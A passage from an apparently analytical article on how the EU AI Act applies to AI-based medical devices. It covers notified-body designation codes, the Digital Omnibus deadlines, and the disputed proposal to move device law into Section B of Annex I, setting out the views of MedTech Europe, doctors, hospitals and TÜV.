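| Software that detects irregular heartbeats in an ECG | AIP 0111 | AIH 0202 (signals and audio) |
| Software that predicts disease from blood-test values | AIP 0112 | AIH 0201 (structured data) |
| A device that uses a large language model to suggest treatments | AIP 0111 | AIH 0301 (generative AI) |

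The list also includes a code for emerging technologies, including AI agents, and the Commission can amend the list as the technology changes. MedTech Europe got the AI-specific codes it had asked for on 1 August 2025. But the codes belong to a separate AI Act designation, so notified bodies still face the second review that the association warned about in 2022.

The codes could also lead notified bodies to specialise. A body might seek approval to assess image analysis but not generative AI, which would leave makers of the newest products with fewer bodies to choose from. Christian Espinosa, who runs the medical cybersecurity company Blue Goat Cyber, told Medical Device Network that he expects more specialist bodies. His company had recently worked with one that handles only software-based devices and AI.

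The European Parliament and Council simplified the application. A body designated under both the MDR and the IVDR has to apply only once. The national authority that handles device-law designations will also run the combined procedure by default, which is close to what MedTech Europe requested in 2022. A body can use a single application and a "unified assessment procedure" for the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for them. The MDR and IVDR were written before the AI Act and had no such procedure when the Omnibus passed. A reform of both regulations, proposed in December 2025, could add one. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has backed the proposal with some changes.

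Bodies notified under medical device law must apply for AI Act designation within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect, by late January 2028. In the meantime, the amended Article 43(3) confirms that they can assess AI if an authority has already checked their independence and competence as part of their existing notification. It is unclear whether an older check of a body's software expertise meets this condition. If it doesn't, the interim power will help few bodies.

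It is also unclear what happens to a body that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision when the 18 months end. Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application, which suggests that the body can continue. But a recital describes the power itself as lasting 18 months, which would mean the body has to stop assessing AI in January 2028, six months before the high-risk duties begin on 2 August. The article should prevail because a recital cannot override the binding text, but a cautious authority might hesitate to let the body continue.

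Team-NB responded to the political deal of May 2026 in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. It noted that designation could not begin until the EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, so Team-NB expected bottlenecks towards the end of the period even with the new start date.

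The exemption for devices already on sale may make the rush smaller than Team-NB fears, but it does not cover new products. If certification still takes 13 to 18 months, a company that wants to launch a diagnostic AI system in September 2028 would need to apply between March and August 2027. Many notified bodies will probably not have their AI Act designation by then, so the company may have to rely on one that is using the interim power.

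## Whether AI rules for devices should sit in device law

MedTech Europe's complaints about notified bodies and software changes both arise because two laws apply to the same device. Guidelines can explain how the laws fit together but cannot remove either one. By 2026 the association wanted lawmakers to put the AI requirements into device law, so that a manufacturer would only have to follow the MDR or the IVDR. Lawmakers could do this by moving both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act.

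### What the move would change

Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, while Section B is mostly about transport, including aircraft, cars and trains. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in Section A products, but almost none apply directly to AI in Section B products. For Section B, the Commission is supposed to add the requirements later, when it writes detailed rules under the product laws.

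The move would not change which devices are high-risk, because Article 6(1) refers to the whole of Annex I. The chest-scan software would keep the label, but the label would have few direct consequences. Under Article 2(2) of the original Act, little more than Article 6(1) itself and some provisions on amending and reviewing the law applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. These duties would no longer apply directly:

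- the requirements for the AI itself in Articles 8 to 15, from risk management and data governance to logs and human oversight
- the manufacturer's other duties, such as quality management under Article 17
- the duties of deployers, such as hospitals, under Article 26
- the AI Act's part of the conformity assessment under Article 43
- the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and on reporting serious incidents, in Articles 72 and 73

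Device law would still apply in full. A notified body would check whether the chest-scan software finds tumours reliably, but it would have no AI Act requirements to check.

The European Commission (2025) proposed the move on 16 December 2025 in COM(2025) 1023, its plan to revise the MDR and IVDR. The German Medical Association (2026) reproduces the main clauses in a position paper. Article 4 of the proposal would move the two regulations from Section A to Section B. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission use delegated acts to add to the general safety and performance requirements, which every device must meet. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission writes and that Parliament or the Council can block.

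The Commission could, for example, add a requirement that diagnostic software keep automatic logs. The maker of the chest-scan software would then need the logs to get its CE mark under the MDR, and its notified body would check them along with the MDR's other requirements.

Under the proposed Article 5(8), the Commission must "take into account" the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15 when it writes such rules for high-risk AI. But neither clause obliges it to write any rules or sets a deadline. It could also take a requirement into account and still leave it out of the rules.

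Moving device law within Annex I might have the odd effect of applying more of the AI Act to some devices in the lowest risk class than to some in the highest. A class I emergency triage tool is high-risk because of Annex III, so it would presumably stay fully under the Act. Almost none of the Act's duties would apply directly to AI that controls a class III surgical device, even though its errors could kill.

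### From a later date to a single route

In August 2025 MedTech Europe asked for clearer guidance and for the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2029, two years later than the AI Act then provided. It wanted implementation that "complements existing sectoral legislation", which assumed that the Act and device law would both continue to apply to devices.

MedTech Europe was asking for more by 13 March 2026, when it responded to the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed that the duties for devices start 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and on 2 August 2028 at the latest. MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) called even that deadline unrealistic, partly because many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that designate notified bodies. The association asked for the duties to start two years after a formal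 declaration that standards, guidance and notified bodies were all ready.

The request did not include a latest start date for the duties. If the Commission had declared everything ready in January 2028, the duties would have started in January 2030, and without a declaration they might never have started. This would have been a much bigger concession than the fixed date of 2029.

The same response asked lawmakers to move medical technology to Section B. MedTech Europe said that devices "would still remain fully subject to the AI Act's requirements", which device law would put into practice. That claim was too strong, because under the Commission's plan devices would be subject only to the requirements that the Commission later chose to write into device law.

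MedTech Europe addressed this problem in its next paper, *MDR/IVDR Revision*, dated 5 May 2026. It insisted that the move "does not amount to deregulation" and proposed an amendment to support that claim. The amendment would require the Commission to adopt a delegated act reflecting the relevant AI Act requirements within 12 months of the revision's entry into force.

MedTech Europe also pointed to aviation, where the EU's aviation safety agency builds AI requirements into its existing safety rules. The association called this approach "already proven successful". The comparison supports the idea that one set of rules can cover both a product and its AI, but it is weak evidence of success because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet started to apply to products in any sector. Aviation also has a central EU agency, while more than 50 notified bodies assess medical devices and could interpret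 new AI requirements differently.

Other business groups took a similar position. BVMed wanted additional requirements from general EU laws "legally integrated into" the MDR. DIHK (2026), which represents Germany's chambers of commerce, complained that the AI Act made the rules for medical software more complex and created overlaps.

### The Digital Omnibus kept devices in Section A

Parliament and the Council had expected to agree on the Digital Omnibus in late April 2026, but disagreements over Annex I delayed them. They reached a deal on 7 May (Fazlioglu, 2026, *Rewriting the rules of AI*), and medical devices stayed in Section A of the annex.

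The lawmakers also replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Device makers got one of the two extra years that MedTech Europe had requested in 2025. Under the Commission's proposal, their duties could have started earlier, but no later.

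MedTech Europe said the deal was "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought", according to Donawa's *MedTech Europe disappointed with EC conclusion on AI Act* (2026). It had lobbied Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors to the EU, together with COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging equipment, and the technology association DIGITALEUROPE. It now planned to use the revision of device law to pursue the single route.

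MedTech Europe's disappointment is easier to understand given that lawmakers did move machinery to Section B, though with conditions that are missing from the Commission's plan for devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary, explains that the Commission must write the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into machinery law, along with those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These rules should apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for other products.

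For devices, the European Parliament and Council instead relied on Article 2(13), under which an AI Act duty applies unless the Commission finds that device law already serves the same purpose. Under the plan for Section B, a duty would not apply to devices until the Commission wrote it into device law. If the Commission did nothing, manufacturers would have all the AI Act's duties under Article 2(13) but almost none under the Section B plan.

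The two approaches also differ for hospitals. Article 2(13), as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to relieve hospitals of their duties as deployers.

### The committee vote on device law

The revision of device law gave MedTech Europe a second chance to make its case. The European Parliament's public health committee (SANT) voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. RAPS reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. That day, the TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

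The committee therefore probably kept the move to Section B, though it may have changed the wording or attached conditions. A condition such as a deadline for the delegated act would make a considerable difference. The draft opinion of Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection, however, had rejected the move.

After this vote, the full Parliament still has to back a position and agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states. Both must then formally adopt that text. Until they do, devices stay in Section A and the start date remains 2 August 2028.

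### Is device law enough for AI?

Doctors and hospitals had opposed the move since at least March 2026. In their open letter, CPME and HOPE argued that device law was not designed for adaptive, data-driven systems. Developers can keep retraining a large language model, and its answers depend on how users phrase their prompts. CPME and HOPE contrasted this with the industrial production of a device, which is deterministic and reproducible. They listed AI agents, communication between machines and automated retrieval of information as new features that device law does not address.

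They also thought the AI Act would keep member states from passing differing rules and would help doctors trust AI enough to use it. The trust argument is weaker, because AI devices would still need certification under device law after the move. But CPME and HOPE wanted that certification to cover automatic logs, which could matter if a patient sued.

MedTech Europe replies that device law has covered medical software, including AI, for decades and already contains many safeguards. It accepts that some AI Act requirements go further, and wants the Commission to add these to device law.

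TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) supports the doctors. The lab, which belongs to the German inspection companies, looked for AI-specific requirements in 12 EU product laws, presumably the 12 then in Section A. It found none in 11 and only partial coverage in machinery law. It concluded that taking these sectors out of the AI Act would be de facto deregulation.

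The count shows that these laws do not single out AI, but they still regulate it. Software that misses tumours can fail the MDR's performance requirements whether or not it uses machine learning. The lab's conclusion is more convincing for the requirements that device law lacks or barely covers, such as automatic logs. These would no longer apply to devices unless the Commission restored them.

The TÜV-Verband made the same case to governments in September, warning of a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) for medical devices in its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *TÜV-Verband warnt vor schwächeren KI-Vorgaben* reports that it timed the warning for the start of a meeting of EU health ministers in Dublin.

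The association's members earn money from testing products, and some are notified bodies. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists preserving independent testing and recertification among its aims for the MDR. This interest is a good reason for caution about its warning of fewer independent tests. The interest matters less for whether AI rules should sit in device law, because notified bodies would assess the devices under either arrangement.

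### Have lawmakers already dealt with the overlap?

On 15 July 2026 a wider coalition joined the doctors and hospitals in opposing the move. CPME's *Open Joint Letter* (2026) called it "an unacceptable rollback" and asked lawmakers to delete it from the revision. The signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists, the digital rights group CDT Europe and ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting.

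The signatories argued that moving the AI rules for devices into device law would address a problem that lawmakers had already solved. Manufacturers can use one set of technical documentation, one quality management system and one EU declaration of conformity for both laws. They report health-related incidents through the existing system for devices, and the same authorities supervise the market. MedTech Europe presents reporting to a single set of authorities as a benefit of the move, but by the signatories' account, manufacturers largely do this already.

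MedTech Europe has a stronger reply on notified bodies. The signatories praised the Digital Omnibus for letting these bodies apply and be assessed only once, but device law did not include this joint procedure when the Omnibus passed. Moving devices to Section B would remove the need for AI Act designation, although lawmakers could also fix the problem by adding the joint procedure to device law.

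The signatories also objected that reopening a question Parliament and the Council had settled only months earlier would create new legal uncertainty. The Commission had proposed the move almost five months before the May deal, so it did not introduce the idea to undo that deal. But manufacturers still have to prepare for AI Act duties that may no longer apply to them directly by the time those duties take effect.

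### Who oversees the AI in a hospital?

On 9 July 2026, the German Medical Association raised the more specific objection that device law has no concept of a "deployer". It broadly supports the revision of device law, including the aim of making conformity assessments cheaper and faster.

Suppose a hospital buys the chest-scan software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to design it so that a radiologist can disregard or override its results. Article 26 requires the hospital to check any input data it controls, monitor the software's operation, report incidents, and assign people to oversee the software. The Commission could restore the design requirement by adding it to the MDR's safety and performance requirements. The hospital's duties would be much harder to restore this way, because those requirements cover the device and its manufacturer.

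The doctors consider this gap serious because physicians are responsible for all of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate that responsibility to an AI system. They argue that lawmakers should write human oversight and deployer duties into the regulation itself because these are too important to leave to delegated acts.

MedTech Europe's amendment does not solve this problem. It covers only the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so a delegated act could satisfy it without mentioning hospitals. The AI Act would have given deployers a common minimum set of duties. Manufacturers could reply that hospitals already have duties under national health law and must follow the instructions for use, but those duties vary between countries.

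The German Medical Association also objects to the Commission's plan to drop two liability rules from the MDR. One requires manufacturers to have enough financial coverage for claims. The other makes the EU representative of a non-EU manufacturer jointly liable for defective devices. The association argues that if lawmakers weaken checks before sale, they should make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation, not harder.

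### How firmly the AI requirements would return

Much of the disagreement about deregulation comes down to what the Commission would have to do after the move. The proposals differ considerably, and the rules for machinery provide a useful comparison:

| Version | What the Commission must do | By when | Deployer duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal for devices | Take Articles 8 to 15 into account if it writes rules on high-risk AI | No deadline | Not covered |
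| MedTech Europe's amendment | Adopt a delegated act reflecting the "relevant" requirements | Within 12 months of the revision's entry into force | Not covered |
| German Medical Association's fallback | Include Articles 8 to 15 and deployer duties, with equal patient safety | Before the move takes effect | Covered |
| Machinery, as adopted | Write in Articles 8 to 15, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting | To apply by 2 August 2028 | Not among the listed duties |

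MedTech Europe's version is closer to the machinery model than to the Commission's proposal for devices, which supports the association's claim that it does not want the requirements to disappear. But the word "relevant" would let the Commission decide which requirements to carry over, and the association would no doubt argue that device law already covers some of them.

The German Medical Association would prefer lawmakers to drop the move or write the AI Act's requirements, including the deployer duties in Article 26, directly into the MDR. As a fallback, it would have the Commission include those duties in delegated acts. Writing them into the MDR would be more reliable, because the proposed power only lets the Commission amend requirements for devices.

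The doctors' condition on timing would be easier to meet. If the revision took effect on 1 September 2027 and devices moved to Section B immediately, MedTech Europe's amendment would give the Commission until 1 September 2028 to adopt the delegated act. Parliament and the Council would then need time to examine it. Patients would lose no protection before 2 August 2028, because the high-risk duties would not have started. After that date, new AI devices could reach the market without meeting either the AI Act's requirements or their replacements.

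Lawmakers could avoid this by delaying the move until the new rules apply, as the German Medical Association asks. Manufacturers would still get a single route through device law, but they might first have to follow the AI Act for a while. Notified bodies would also have to decide whether to seek AI Act designation before the deadline in late January 2028, possibly without knowing how long they would need it.
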